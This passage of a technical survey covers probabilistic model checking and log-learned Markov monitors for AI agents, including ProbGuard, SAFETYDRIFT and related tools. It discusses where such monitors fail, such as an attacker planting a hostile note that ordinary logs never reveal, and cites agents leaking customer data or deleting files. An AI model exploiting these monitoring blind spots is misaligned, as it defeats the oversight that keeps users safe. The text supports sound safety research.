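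$$\pi(s) = O(f(I(s))).$$

The encoder $I$ turns the state $s$ into a prompt, $f$ is the language model, and the parser $O$ turns the reply into an action. If the reply contains no valid action, the parser uses a default action or reports an error. The result applies only to this combination of encoder, model and parser, so rewording the prompt means repeating the check.

One of the environments is Frozen Lake, a grid of 16 icy tiles with four holes. The agent has to get from the top-left tile to the bottom-right one. With probability 1/3 it moves in the direction it chose, and otherwise it slips to one side or the other. If the policy outputs "down" on the first tile, the agent moves down, slips right, or slips left into the border and stays where it is. The tool adds the two new tiles to the chain and queries the policy about each in turn.

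### Five small language models on three tasks

In the other two environments, a taxi must not run out of fuel and a trader in a simplified stock market must not go bankrupt. The prompts explained the task, gave the current state and asked for the name of an action. For the taxi, the state given in the prompt included only the taxi's position, its remaining fuel and the location of the gas station, although the MDP also tracks passengers.

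Gross and colleagues tested five small open models that run on an ordinary PC. For comparison, they checked neural networks trained on the same tasks by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy by trial and error to earn more reward. The table gives the probability of failure with no limit on steps, the number of states in the chain and the time taken.

| Policy | Taxi runs out of fuel | Agent falls into a hole | Trader goes bankrupt |
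|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 (6 states, 34 s) | 0.98 (17 states, 15,276 s) | No result after 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 (11 states, 13 s) | 0.97 (17 states, 13 s) | 0.15 (691 states, 678 s) |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 (11 states, 7 s) | 0.96 (17 states, 3 s) | 0 (48 states, 10 s) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 (11 states, 21 s) | 0.96 (17 states, 14 s) | 0 (94 states, 133 s) |
| Mistral 7B | 1 (11 states, 5 s) | 0 (4 states, 0.5 s) | 0 (48 states, 8 s) |
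| Reinforcement learning | 0 (252 states, 5 s) | 0.18 (14 states, under 1 s) | 0 (130 states, under 1 s) |

The language models mostly did worse than the trained networks, and some of their good results are misleading. Mistral never fell into a hole, but its chain has only four states and ten transitions. Only a policy that chooses "up" on every tile of the top row produces such a chain, so the agent stays in that row and never reaches the goal. DeepSeek's taxi never ran out of fuel, but in two of its six states the reply contained no valid action, so the parser supplied one. An agent can also avoid unsafe states by doing nothing, such as a trader who never buys and so can't go bankrupt. A check of the unsafe set therefore needs a second query about whether the agent completes its task.

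The language models' taxi chains have exactly as many transitions as states. Each state therefore has a single successor, so the probability of failure can only be 0 or 1.

### The cost of querying every state

Running the language models took nearly all of the time. DeepSeek was the smallest of the five but by far the slowest, probably because it generates a long chain of reasoning before answering. On Frozen Lake it took about 15 minutes per state.

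Llama took about one second per state in the stock market environment. At that rate, querying $10^7$ states, which PRISM can handle, would take 116 days. Running the queries in parallel would shorten this but not reduce the number of calls. For a language model, the number of queries therefore becomes impractical well before the model checker reaches its limit.

### Why the policy must be memoryless

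The tool visits each state once and records one action for it. This works only if the policy is *memoryless*, meaning its choice depends only on the current state. If an agent replies "down" on its first visit to a tile and "right" on its second, no single action describes what it does on that tile.

An analyst can still check a policy with limited memory by making that memory part of the state. If the prompt includes the last $m$ observations, each with $n$ possible values, there are up to $n^m$ prompts to query. With the 16 tiles of Frozen Lake, the maximum is 256 prompts for $m=2$ and about a million for $m=5$.

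Many of these sequences are impossible because the agent can't jump across the grid. Even if only three tiles can follow each tile, however, $16 \times 3^{m-1}$ sequences remain, or about 315,000 for $m=10$. At the speeds in the table, Gemma 3n would need about 15 hours to answer them all and DeepSeek about nine years. An agent that rereads its whole transcript has the full context window as its state, which rules out exhaustive querying.

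### What fixing the seed removes

Gross and colleagues fixed the random seed, the number that determines a language model's random draws, so that the same prompt always produced the same reply. The chain then includes the environment's randomness but not the policy's.

This can change the risk considerably. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a file agent visits the same state ten times per run, and that on each visit the language model deletes something valuable with probability 0.01. With a fixed seed, it gives the same reply on all ten visits, so the check computes a risk of 0 for about 99% of seeds and 1 for the rest, which averages to 0.01. With a fresh draw on each visit, the risk is $1-0.99^{10} \approx 0.096$.

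To check a policy that samples its actions, the analyst needs the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action and has to follow all the actions that the policy might take. The transition probabilities of the chain are then

$$P(s,s') = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, P(s,a,s').$$

Gross and Spieker, in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, compared this method with a shortcut that follows only the most likely action in each state. They tested neural networks trained on simple games, including one in which a climber has to avoid falling objects. In that game, the shortcut gave a collision probability of 0, but the probability for the policy as it actually plays was 1. This is probably because the query had no limit on steps, so a small risk at each step was enough to bring the probability to 1, as with the service agent.

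In another game, an agent has to avoid two moving obstacles for 100 steps. Both methods gave a collision probability of 0.84, but following every action increased the number of states from 625 to 15,625 and the time from 1.5 to 1,325 seconds. When Gross and Spieker left the agent's choices open instead of querying the network, checking all 15,625 states took two seconds. The maximum collision probability over all possible choices was 1, which doesn't measure how safe this particular policy is.

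Language models are harder to check in this way. Ollama, the program that Gross and colleagues used to run the models, did not give access to next-token probabilities. An analyst could estimate the action probabilities by repeating each query, but estimating a probability near one half to within 0.01, with 95% confidence, takes about 9,600 repetitions per state. The check would also no longer be exact, because the chain would contain estimates.

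Gross (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* that setting a language model's temperature to 0, which makes it pick the most likely token every time, does not guarantee identical replies when the model runs in the cloud. The recorded chain may therefore describe a policy that the service no longer follows.

### Small networks written by language models

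Gross avoids both the slow queries and the changing replies by having the language model write a small neural network, which then acts as the policy. The language model receives the environment's PRISM code, the safety requirement and a short description, and it outputs all of the network's weights. The largest networks had two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Each network always gives the same answer for the same state and is quick to query, so the check could cover environments with up to 16,496 states.

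The two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, are much newer than the five in the earlier study. Each wrote three networks for each of three environments, and all 18 networks achieved the highest possible probability of success at the first attempt. On Frozen Lake that probability is 0.822, which matches the 0.18 risk of the earlier reinforcement-learning policy. However, the environments are public benchmarks, so the models may have seen solutions during training.

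The experiments also show why it matters which states a policy can reach. In one environment, a taxi has to complete two jobs and refuel on the way. Two of the networks picked an optimal action in only 39% of the states, yet they completed both jobs with probability 1, because they never reached the states where their mistakes mattered.

The opposite happened when Gross added the requirement that the taxi never carry a passenger with less than four units of fuel. One network met this requirement with probability 1, although it chose the best action in 37.9% of states. The language model then edited the network's weights to correct its actions in individual states, which raised this share to 98.4% but reduced the probability of meeting the requirement to 0. After the model checker reported the failure, one more edit fixed it. In *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model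 Checking*, Gross and Spieker (2026) likewise warn that a language model can name the best action in individual states and still fail to reach the goal when it acts as the policy.

### Neural policies over continuous states

Querying every state is impossible if the states are continuous, as with the angle and speed of a pendulum. Bacci and Parker (2020) developed MOSAIC for this case in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It covers the state space with boxes, each defined by a range for every variable, and treats each box as an abstract state.

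The controller is a neural network that maps each state to an action, and the environment is a known function $E(s,a)$ that gives the next state. The randomness comes from faults in carrying out the action. In the experiments, each action had a 0.2 probability of running twice instead of once.

The method builds a finite MDP as follows:

1. It calculates bounds on the network's output over a box. If the bounds show that the network picks the same action everywhere in the box, the box stays whole. Otherwise, the method cuts it in half and tries again.
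2. Each of the resulting pieces becomes one choice in the MDP. A scheduler that selects a piece is in effect deciding where in the box the system really is.
3. For each piece and each possible fault, the method calculates a new box that contains every state the system could move to.
4. It repeats this for the new boxes up to the horizon $k$, and counts a box as failed if any state in it is a failure.

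For every real state $s$ in a box $\hat{s}$, Bacci and Parker's theorem states that

$$\Pr\nolimits_s(\text{failure within } k \text{ steps}) \;\le\; \Pr\nolimits^{\max}_{\hat{s}}(\text{failure within } k \text{ steps}).$$

As in other sound abstractions, a scheduler can reproduce the real system's behaviour by choosing the piece that contains $s$. Whatever fault occurs, the real system then moves to a state inside the corresponding new box.

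Bacci and Parker tested the method on a pendulum and on a cart that balances a pole, both with networks of three layers of 64 neurons. All their results are for a horizon of seven steps. For the pendulum, the MDP had about 160,000 states and the calculation took roughly 50 minutes. They then split the initial boxes whose bounds were too high and recalculated. After 50 rounds, the MDP had about 225,000 states and the bound was 0 in new areas, meaning that failure within seven steps is impossible from those areas. For the cart, the MDP had up to 75,000 states, and the bounds were close to 0 over large parts of the state space.

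The size comes from covering all the starting states at once. From a single starting state, two possible outcomes per step give at most $2^7 = 128$ different runs, which are easy to list.

The bounds also get looser as the horizon grows, because each new box contains states that the real system cannot reach and the next step starts from all of them. For example, suppose each step rotates a square region by 45 degrees without changing its size. The smallest upright box around the rotated square has sides $\sqrt{2}$ times as long. If the method draws such a box at every step, the box's sides are about 11 times as long as the original square's after seven steps. Splitting the boxes reduces this error but adds states.

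### Later methods for neural policies

Gross and Spieker, in their paper on sampled actions, describe two direct successors. Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021) used regions with sloping sides, which can fit the reachable states more closely than boxes, and showed that some controllers stay safe indefinitely. Bacci and Parker (2022) extended the method to networks that choose actions at random. The action probabilities vary within a region, so their finite model gives each transition an interval of probabilities. Gross and Spieker note that all these methods scale poorly to networks with many layers and neurons, because they analyse the network's internals. Querying the policy state by state works for a network of any size, but only if there are finitely many states.

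Policies are still difficult to verify over long horizons. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) reports that the most mature tools check single decisions, such as whether a robot could ever drive forward when an obstacle is directly ahead. Methods that follow a policy over many steps become more conservative as the horizon grows, and they need repeated splitting to stay precise.

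Some researchers instead look for a *barrier function*, which defines a boundary between safe and unsafe states that the controller must never let the system cross. This can guarantee safety over long horizons without following each step. But when the barrier is itself a neural network, it must also be verified, so Marzari and colleagues conclude that the approach only moves the burden of verification to the barrier.

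### The model and what it leaves out

An exhaustive check on a finite MDP covers every run of the policy in the model, however long or unlikely, but it doesn't cover anything the model omits. The pendulum's bounds, for example, assume that repeated actions are the only fault, so they don't apply if the motor sometimes fails to respond.

A small change to the model can change the result of a check. Gross tested six networks that had completed two taxi jobs with probability 1 on a model with three jobs. Four succeeded again with probability 1, and the other two succeeded with probability 0. The first check could not have detected these failures because the two-job model ends before the states in which they occur.

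Researchers have begun to apply the same kind of check to medical decisions. *COOL-MC* (2026) checks a neural network that orders blood platelets for a hospital's stock, and *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) checks learned treatment policies for sepsis. The results are exact for the modelled demand and patients, so their practical value depends on how well those models match real hospitals. To check a file agent this way, an analyst would have to specify what every tool does in every state and how likely each user reply is.

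### How long a plan can be

Dantas and colleagues estimate in their August 2026 survey that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. None of the studies they reviewed applied model checking to tasks like those in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, where a plan may involve hundreds of actions. By comparison, the agents that Lin and colleagues measured averaged 12 to 63 turns to resolve a GitHub issue.

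The range of 5 to 30 is a rough guide at best. The survey attributes it to Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), but their paper, *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, reports no range of plan lengths and studies fixed written plans, not policies. A language model translates each plan into a formal model and a goal, and a model checker decides whether the plan reaches the goal. With GPT-5, the verdict was correct for 95.9% of plans, excluding the 6.9% for which the check gave no verdict. Asking GPT-5 directly whether the plan was valid gave the correct answer 99.6% of the time. Some of the formal models also passed the check without fully matching their plans.

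Plan length also differs from the number of states. A Frozen Lake run can last for any number of steps, but its chain has at most 17 states. Similarly, Dantas and colleagues report that the tool AgentProof checks workflow graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second. These graphs are fixed in advance, whereas most deployed agents choose their next steps as they go.

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) handles longer tasks by breaking them into parts. Before an agent calls any tool, a language model writes a plan with explicit branches, and a program verifier checks it against the tools' requirements and the organisation's rules. The verifier works with conditions, such as "the booking is less than 24 hours old", so it doesn't have to list every state. Standard procedures, such as cancelling a reservation, have their own proofs, so a larger plan can treat each as a single step.

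Across 207 tasks and four language models, agents using this system never broke a formalised rule, while the best alternative complied in at most 93% of cases. The language model may still depart from its plan, so a monitor checks every tool call before it runs. The monitor also checks what each tool returns, and the system stops the run if a result contradicts the tool's specification, because the proof relied on that specification being correct.

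## Models learned from logs of agent runs

Few developers have a complete model of their agent's environment, but most have logs of past runs. Several researchers therefore estimate the model from these logs, which record the combined behaviour of the language model, its tools and its users.

### From logged runs to a probability of harm

The basic method has five steps:

1. Choose the predicates that define the abstract states.
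2. Replace every configuration in the logs with its abstract state, so that each run becomes a sequence of states.
3. Count the transitions. Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of times state $j$ came directly after state $i$, and $n_i$ the total number of transitions out of $i$.
4. Turn the counts into probabilities, often after smoothing them.
5. Pass the resulting Markov chain to a model checker, which computes the probability of reaching an unsafe state.

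ProbGuard, a monitor released in 2025 and revised in 2026, learns its model from logs of agent runs. It takes its predicates from the safety rule. One rule for household robots is that the robot must never leave the kitchen for longer than a set time while the stove is on. The predicates are "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "the time limit has passed", so there are at most eight abstract states. The unsafe state is the one in which the stove is on, the agent is outside the kitchen and the limit has passed. In this example, 31 of the 184 logged transitions out of one state led to one particular next state, so the estimated probability of that transition is 16.85%.

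Plain counting gives a probability of zero to anything that never happened in the logs. The file agent from the first section does harm on 2% of its unconfirmed turns, so the chance of seeing no harm in 50 such turns is $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%. The model would then give a risk of zero. *Smoothing* prevents this by adding a small number $\alpha$ to every count. ProbGuard smooths only the transitions that its developers consider possible:

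$$\hat P(s_j \mid s_i) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{n_{ij}+\alpha}{n_i+k_i\alpha} & \text{if the transition is valid,} \\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $k_i$ is the number of valid next states and $\alpha = 1$. With three valid next states, the estimate in the stove example would rise only from 16.85% to $32/187$, or 17.1%. But smoothing matters a great deal when a harm is absent from the logs. Suppose the file agent's logs contain no harm, and that it stayed unconfirmed on 60% of turns and got confirmation on the other 40%.

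| Logged turns | Risk without smoothing | Risk with smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.045 |
| 500 | 0 | 0.005 |

The smoothed risk depends entirely on the number of turns, since no harm occurred in any of them. At 50 turns, it is close to the true value of 0.05 only by luck. Smoothing is therefore no substitute for a sound bound. It also leaves the probability of a transition at zero if the developer has wrongly declared that transition impossible, however much data is collected.

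### Warnings in the kitchen and on the road

While an agent works, ProbGuard looks up the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state. If this is below a threshold $\theta$, the monitor either stops the run or adds a warning to the agent's prompt. For example, an agent about to leave the kitchen with the stove on might have a 0.86 probability of staying safe. With $\theta = 0.9$, the monitor would warn the agent which rule it is likely to break and which transition is the problem.

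The developers tested this on simulated household tasks from the SafeAgentBench benchmark, using an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly weak model. They learned a chain for each task from 30 runs.

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Warning, $\theta = 0.9$ | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Stop, $\theta = 0.9$ | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Stop, $\theta = 0.5$ | 21.35% | 41.14% |
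| Stop, $\theta = 0.3$ | 29.17% | 48.96% |

Warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the baseline's task completion. Stopping the run at the same threshold reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but the agent completed less than a fifth as many tasks as the baseline. Warnings look like the better option here, because stopping at $\theta = 0.3$ allowed about as many completed tasks as the warnings but twice as many unsafe runs.

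The second test used Apollo, a driving system made of neural networks and hand-written control logic. Apollo has no language model, so the test covers only the monitoring method. Some traffic rules set deadlines, such as the rule that a car must set off within ten seconds of a green light. The abstract state includes a countdown for these rules, so a missed deadline is an unsafe state like any other.

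At $\theta = 0.3$, ProbGuard raised no false alarms on safe drives from six scenarios and warned before the violation in all seven unsafe scenarios. Average warning times reached 15.84 seconds, but in three of the seven scenarios they were under a second, which is probably too short to help. Raising the threshold to 0.7 extended the longest warning time to 38.66 seconds, but the false-alarm rate on safe drives rose to 100%, so a warning no longer helped distinguish unsafe drives from safe ones.

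### How many runs the guarantee needs

ProbGuard's developers also prove a guarantee about sample size. Let $p$ be the probability of staying safe in the agent's true Markov chain and $\hat p$ the probability in the learned one. If enough runs are available, then

$$\Pr\big(|\hat p - p| \le \varepsilon\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, for example, the estimate has at least a 95% chance of being within 0.1 of the true value.

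The number of visits needed to each state grows with the square of a *conditioning number*, which measures how much the chain can magnify small errors. Suppose an agent stays in its working state with probability 0.999 per step, does harm with probability 0.0005 and finishes safely with probability 0.0005. Its total risk of harm is 0.5. If the estimates are 0.0006 for harm and 0.0004 for finishing safely, the computed risk is 0.6. The error of 0.1 in the risk is a thousand times the error of 0.0001 in each estimate.

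For the household tasks, the conditioning number was between 1 and 481, and the guarantee required between 530 and about 100,000 runs. For driving, the conditioning number was between $10^7$ and $10^8$, because a car stays in the same abstract state more than 99.9% of the time. The developers therefore dropped smoothing for the driving models and used a weaker guarantee, which covers only the reachability probability the monitor checks and requires between 185 and 1,016 runs. All the experiments used 30 runs per task or scenario, so neither guarantee applies to any of the reported results, as the developers acknowledge.

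The figure of 185 is worth comparing with a much simpler method. By Hoeffding's inequality, 185 independent runs are also enough to estimate the share of runs that end in harm to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, just by counting them:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2 \times 0.1^2} \approx 184.4.$$

Counting whole runs requires no abstract states or Markov assumption, so an analyst who only wants the overall risk of a task, for runs like those in the logs, may not need a chain. But a chain also estimates the risk from each intermediate state, which a monitor needs in order to act during a run.

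The guarantee for the chain assumes that the logged runs are independent and come from the conditions in which the agent will be used. By default, ProbGuard samples its inputs uniformly, which may not match what users ask for. The guarantee also assumes that the agent behaves as a Markov chain on the chosen abstract states. The developers list this last assumption among the main threats to their results and state that the guarantee does not cover a poor choice of states.

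### Learning a decision process

A learned model can also keep the agent's choices separate from their outcomes. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) describes a tool that learns an MDP and updates it while the agent runs. The developer defines the states and actions in a configuration file. The tool records each transition, recalculates the observed frequencies and periodically calls the model checker Storm.

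The demonstration uses RepairAgent, a language-model agent that fixes software bugs, with states such as "collect information" and "try to fix the bug". Koohestani illustrates the idea with an agent that forms a hypothesis and then searches the code base 75% of the time and looks for similar function calls 25% of the time. The paper is a proof of concept and contains no safety measurements.

Continual updating helps when an agent changes, though an estimate based on simple frequencies reacts slowly. Suppose a file agent did harm on 1% of 10,000 logged turns, and a new language model then raises the rate to 10%. After 100 more turns, the estimate is only $110/10{,}100$, or 1.1%. To track the change faster, the analyst would have to discard the old data or give it less weight.

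Defining the states by hand is laborious, and the definitions may need changing whenever the agent does. Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues (2026), in *TriCEGAR*, learn them from the logs with a decision tree. At each branch, the tree picks the predicate that reveals most about which tool the agent will call next. If $B$ is a set of logged configurations and a predicate divides it into $B_{\text{true}}$ and $B_{\text{false}}$, the information gained is

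$$H(A \mid B) - \sum_{b} \frac{|B_b|}{|B|}\, H(A \mid B_b),$$

where $H(A \mid B)$ is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the next tool call. Say the file agent asked the user after 50 of 100 logged configurations and deleted after the other 50, so that the entropy is 1 bit. The user had confirmed in 40 of them, and the agent deleted every time. In the remaining 60, it asked 50 times and deleted 10 times. The predicate "the user has confirmed" then gains 0.61 bits, so the tree would probably use it.

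This criterion can miss facts that matter for safety. If the agent is equally likely to delete in private folders and on a shared drive, splitting by folder type gains nothing, so the tree would merge the two states even if deletions on the shared drive are four times as harmful. Koohestani and colleagues plan to split such states using counterexamples from the model checker, but they have not yet implemented this.

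They tried the prototype on 1,000 ordinary runs of randomised file operations and 1,000 runs with injected anomalies, such as extreme lengths or an unusual ratio of reads to writes. It flagged both kinds of anomaly but raised many false alarms for the ratios. The detector multiplies the probabilities of a run's transitions and flags the run if the product is unusually low. The tool leaves the counts unsmoothed, which makes sense for detecting anomalies because a transition that has never occurred before should stand out. If the model is used to estimate risk, however, unsmoothed counts give any accident missing from the logs a probability of zero.

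AgentGuard's example uses the maximum probability of success, and TriCEGAR's prototype computes that and the minimum probability of failure. Both quantities assume that the agent always makes the best available choice. A safety check instead needs the maximum probability of failure, or a Markov chain that includes how often the agent actually makes each choice.

### Five levels of risk

Some violations build up from steps that each look harmless, such as reading customer records, saving a summary and emailing it outside the company. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) tracks this with three facts about a run: the most sensitive data the agent has seen so far, the most powerful kind of tool it has used so far, and whether its actions can be undone. These give 60 combinations, which twelve fixed rules reduce to five levels of risk. The sensitivity and tool-power levels never fall during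 a run, so the state retains some of the run's history.

They ran Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks in four categories, for a total of 357 runs. They estimated the following probabilities from 285 of these runs, which contained 2,375 transitions.

| From | Safe | Mild | Elevated | Critical | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| Mild | 0 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
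| Elevated | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Critical | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Violated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An agent at the mild level has a 13% chance of a violation on its next step, almost twice that of an agent at the critical level. Over five steps, the risk is 46.3% from the mild level and 29.5% from the critical level. This ordering suggests a problem with the states. Mild states occurred disproportionately in communication tasks, where every run ended in a violation, while critical states were spread over all task categories.

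### Sampling error and abstraction error

The 46.3% figure can be wrong for two reasons. One is *sampling error*, which arises because the logs are finite. The 95% confidence interval for the 13% jump runs from 11% to 16%. If we put each end into the table and adjust the probability of staying at the mild level to match, the five-step risk ranges from about 41% to 52%.

*Abstraction error* arises because one state covers situations with different risks. When Dhodapkar and Pishori fitted a separate chain for each task category, the five-step risk from the mild level was 85.1% for communication tasks, while the risk for system administration and debugging was below 5% from every level. The overall figure is badly wrong for both groups. Logging more runs with the same mix of tasks would make that figure more precise but would not correct the error.

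Write $\hat p$ for the learned risk, $p^*$ for the risk that the same method would give with unlimited logs, and $p$ for the agent's true risk. Then

$$|\hat p - p| \;\le\; \underbrace{|\hat p - p^*|}_{\text{sampling error}} + \underbrace{|p^* - p|}_{\text{abstraction error}}.$$

A guarantee like ProbGuard's limits only the first term. In the earlier hostile-note example, the chain gave a risk of 0.41 over a hundred visits when the true risk was 0.05. We assumed that the logs matched the true frequencies exactly, so the whole difference was abstraction error.

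Confidence intervals and sample sizes do not reveal this second kind of error. An analyst has to check for it separately, either by comparing subgroups, as Dhodapkar and Pishori did, or by using statistical tests such as those in the tool TraceToChain. Dhodapkar and Pishori's test rejected the Markov assumption for the five-level chain, although adding the previous state did not change how many violations their monitor caught.

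The chain also gives every agent a 100% probability of an eventual violation. Dhodapkar and Pishori attribute this to risk levels that can only rise, but the result depends just as much on the chain having no state for finished runs. The real runs ended after 2 to 25 steps, and only 4% of the system administration runs included a violation.

### What the risk monitor adds to the type of task

Dhodapkar and Pishori used the separate chains to build a monitor. On 72 test runs, it caught 94.7% of violations, an average of 3.7 steps in advance, and raised false alarms on 11.8% of safe runs. A language model that judged each step by itself caught 52.6% of violations and raised false alarms on 38.2% of safe runs.

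However, most of this success could come from knowing the type of task. Across all 357 runs, 180 of the 186 violations occurred in communication or data-handling tasks, as did 20 of the 171 safe runs. A rule that flagged every task of those two types before it started would have caught 96.8% of violations and falsely flagged 11.7% of safe runs. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the transition probabilities add much.

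The violation rates may be too high because the monitor checks which tools the agent used and how sensitive the files were, but not what the agent sent. An agent that reads customer records and emails a summary with all personal details removed can still count as having leaked data. This may partly explain why all 100 communication runs ended in a violation.

### One automaton for four language models

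A simpler approach needs no predicates. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, use the agent's most recent activity, such as a particular tool call or a message from the user, as its state. An agent with 24 kinds of activity therefore has 25 states, including the initial one. Across twelve public datasets, the automata had 7 to 43 states.

An automaton's fit is the share of steps it allows when held-out runs are replayed. This share averaged at least 99.7% in every dataset. The automata also rejected all of the random sequences and at least 99.9% of the shuffled real ones in the datasets tested, so they do not accept everything.

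The learned automata are still too coarse for many safety rules. A file agent that has just listed a folder is in the same state of the automaton whether or not the user has confirmed a deletion. If the logs contain deletions directly after listings, the automaton allows a deletion in both cases.

Cho and colleagues built a single automaton from runs of GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on tau2-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. The automaton fitted each model's runs perfectly. This suggests that the tools, tasks and prompts largely determine which activity can follow which, at least on this benchmark and for these older models.

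The transition probabilities did differ between models, and a risk estimate depends on them. To see how much this matters, the authors trained classifiers to predict task failure and measured them by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The average was 0.877 when training and test runs came from the same language model and 0.786 when they came from different ones. A developer who switches models may therefore be able to keep the states but should estimate the probabilities again.

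### ProbGuard without its predicates

Cho and colleagues also reran ProbGuard on five of their datasets. On runs of the coding agent SWE-agent, ProbGuard scored an AUROC of 0.683, and their own method scored 0.799. ProbGuard averaged 0.641 over all five datasets, compared with 0.817 for their method.

The comparison puts ProbGuard at a disadvantage. Its predicates normally describe facts that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on. These datasets had no such predicates, so Cho and colleagues used activities as states. They also had no definition of harm to work from, so they chose the "unsafe" activities by how much more often each appeared in failed runs than in successful ones. Editing a file could then count as unsafe because stuck agents tend to edit a lot.

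Another difference is that the scores measure how well each method predicts task failure, not unsafe behaviour, and an agent can fail to fix a bug without harming anything. One of the twelve datasets, ATBench, labels runs as safe or unsafe, but the rerun did not include it.

In one respect, the authors were generous. They tried 20 settings for ProbGuard on each dataset and reported the best result.

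They attribute ProbGuard's lower scores partly to too few visits to each state. This is hard to accept, because both methods had essentially the same states in the rerun, one for each activity. Their own classifier more likely scored higher because it learned from labelled runs and also used message lengths, error rates and other details of what happened in each state. In another of their tests on SWE-agent, a score based only on transition probabilities reached 0.626, while the fuller set of features reached 0.813. The rerun shows that these details help to predict task failure, but not how well ProbGuard predicts harm when it has suitable predicates.

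### Risks that the logs leave out

A learned model describes the average behaviour of one version of an agent under the conditions in the logs. If those conditions continue and the model's states are adequate, it can estimate how often the agent will do harm and which states are most likely to lead to harm.

A model learned from logs gives little information about events that never occurred in them. If no harm appears in $n$ independent runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the risk per run is about $3/n$. After 30 runs, the number ProbGuard used per task, the risk could still be almost 10%. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 harmless runs.

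New versions of the agent raise a similar difficulty. Dhodapkar and Pishori repeated some of their tasks with Claude Haiku and found an 11.6% probability of jumping from mild risk to a violation, compared with 11.9% for Sonnet. But they had only 19 runs with Haiku, too few to conclude that the models behave alike.

The monitor can also make its own model out of date. ProbGuard learns a chain from runs without warnings, then changes the agent's behaviour by adding warnings to the prompt. The chain no longer describes an agent that has just received a warning. ProbGuard's developers avoided this problem when they measured the effect of the warnings, because they counted unsafe runs directly.

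Adversaries are even harder to account for, because they can choose the conditions under which the agent runs. In the hostile-note example, an attacker who planted the note in every run would raise the ten-visit risk from 0.05 to nearly 1, and an analyst could not have discovered this from any number of ordinary logs. To cover such cases, the analyst can treat every unlogged action as if it led to harm, which gives a higher but safer bound on the risk.

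## Statistical tests of whether the finite state is sufficient

Collecting more logs does not correct abstraction error, but logs can sometimes reveal it. Under the Markov assumption, the previous abstract state should be no help in predicting the next one if the analyst already knows the present state and the action:

$$\Pr(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, s_{t-1}) = \Pr(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Suppose the file agent's logs contain 1,000 turns on which it asked an unconfirmed user for permission. On 500 of them this was the first request, and the user confirmed 200 times. On the other 500 the user had just ignored a request, and confirmed only 150 times. If history made no difference, we would expect about 175 confirmations in each group. A likelihood-ratio test measures how far the observed counts $O$ are from the expected counts $E$, adding up confirmations and non-confirmations in both groups:

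$$G^2 = 2\sum O \ln\frac{O}{E} \approx 11.0.$$

If the Markov assumption held, a value this high would occur less than once in 1,000 tests, so the analyst rejects the assumption. The analyst can then add the predicate "the user has ignored a request" to the state and test again.

Transition probabilities can also *drift*, or change as a run goes on. The analyst checks for this by comparing early turns with late ones in the same way. A missing predicate can look like drift. In the hostile-note example, the rate of harm in the logs falls from 4% on the first visit to 0.8% on the second, although no individual run becomes safer.

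Another check can detect both memory and drift. In a Markov chain with constant probabilities, the two-step transition matrix is the square of the one-step matrix. The original file agent stays unconfirmed with probability 0.60 per turn, so it should still be unconfirmed after two turns with probability 0.36. If the observed frequency in the logs is 0.45, something is wrong with the model. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) applies this check to hidden "regimes" decoded from reasoning models, and compares the prediction errors with those for shuffled sequences. A shuffled sequence has no memory, so its error reflects only limited data. The reasoning models' errors were mostly well below that level. However, the paper did not test logs of agents using tools.

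### Memory in the agent's choices

A Markov chain of an agent's behaviour includes the policy, so anything in the transcript that influences the language model can violate the Markov assumption. *AutoTool* (Jia and Li, 2025) recorded 6,014 tool calls over 322 runs of a ReAct agent in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulator of science experiments. The uncertainty about the next tool was 3.50 bits with no history, 2.52 bits given the last tool and 1.93 bits given the last two. A likelihood-ratio test favoured the model with two tools of history ($G^2 = 5437$, $p < 0.001$).

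This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the larger model has 3,914 extra parameters, or one for every one and a half tool calls. The usual formula for $p$ is unreliable with so little data per parameter, and the measured uncertainty falls automatically when most pairs of tools are rare. The Akaike information criterion (AIC), another common way to compare models, adds a penalty of 2 for each parameter. The extra parameters would add 7,828, more than the 5,437 gained in fit, so AIC would keep the model with one tool of history even though the test based on $p$ rejects it.

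A ReAct agent rereads its transcript, so its choice of tool probably depends on more than the last tool it used. This dependence doesn't affect an MDP that leaves the agent's choices open.

### Testing a chain before using it

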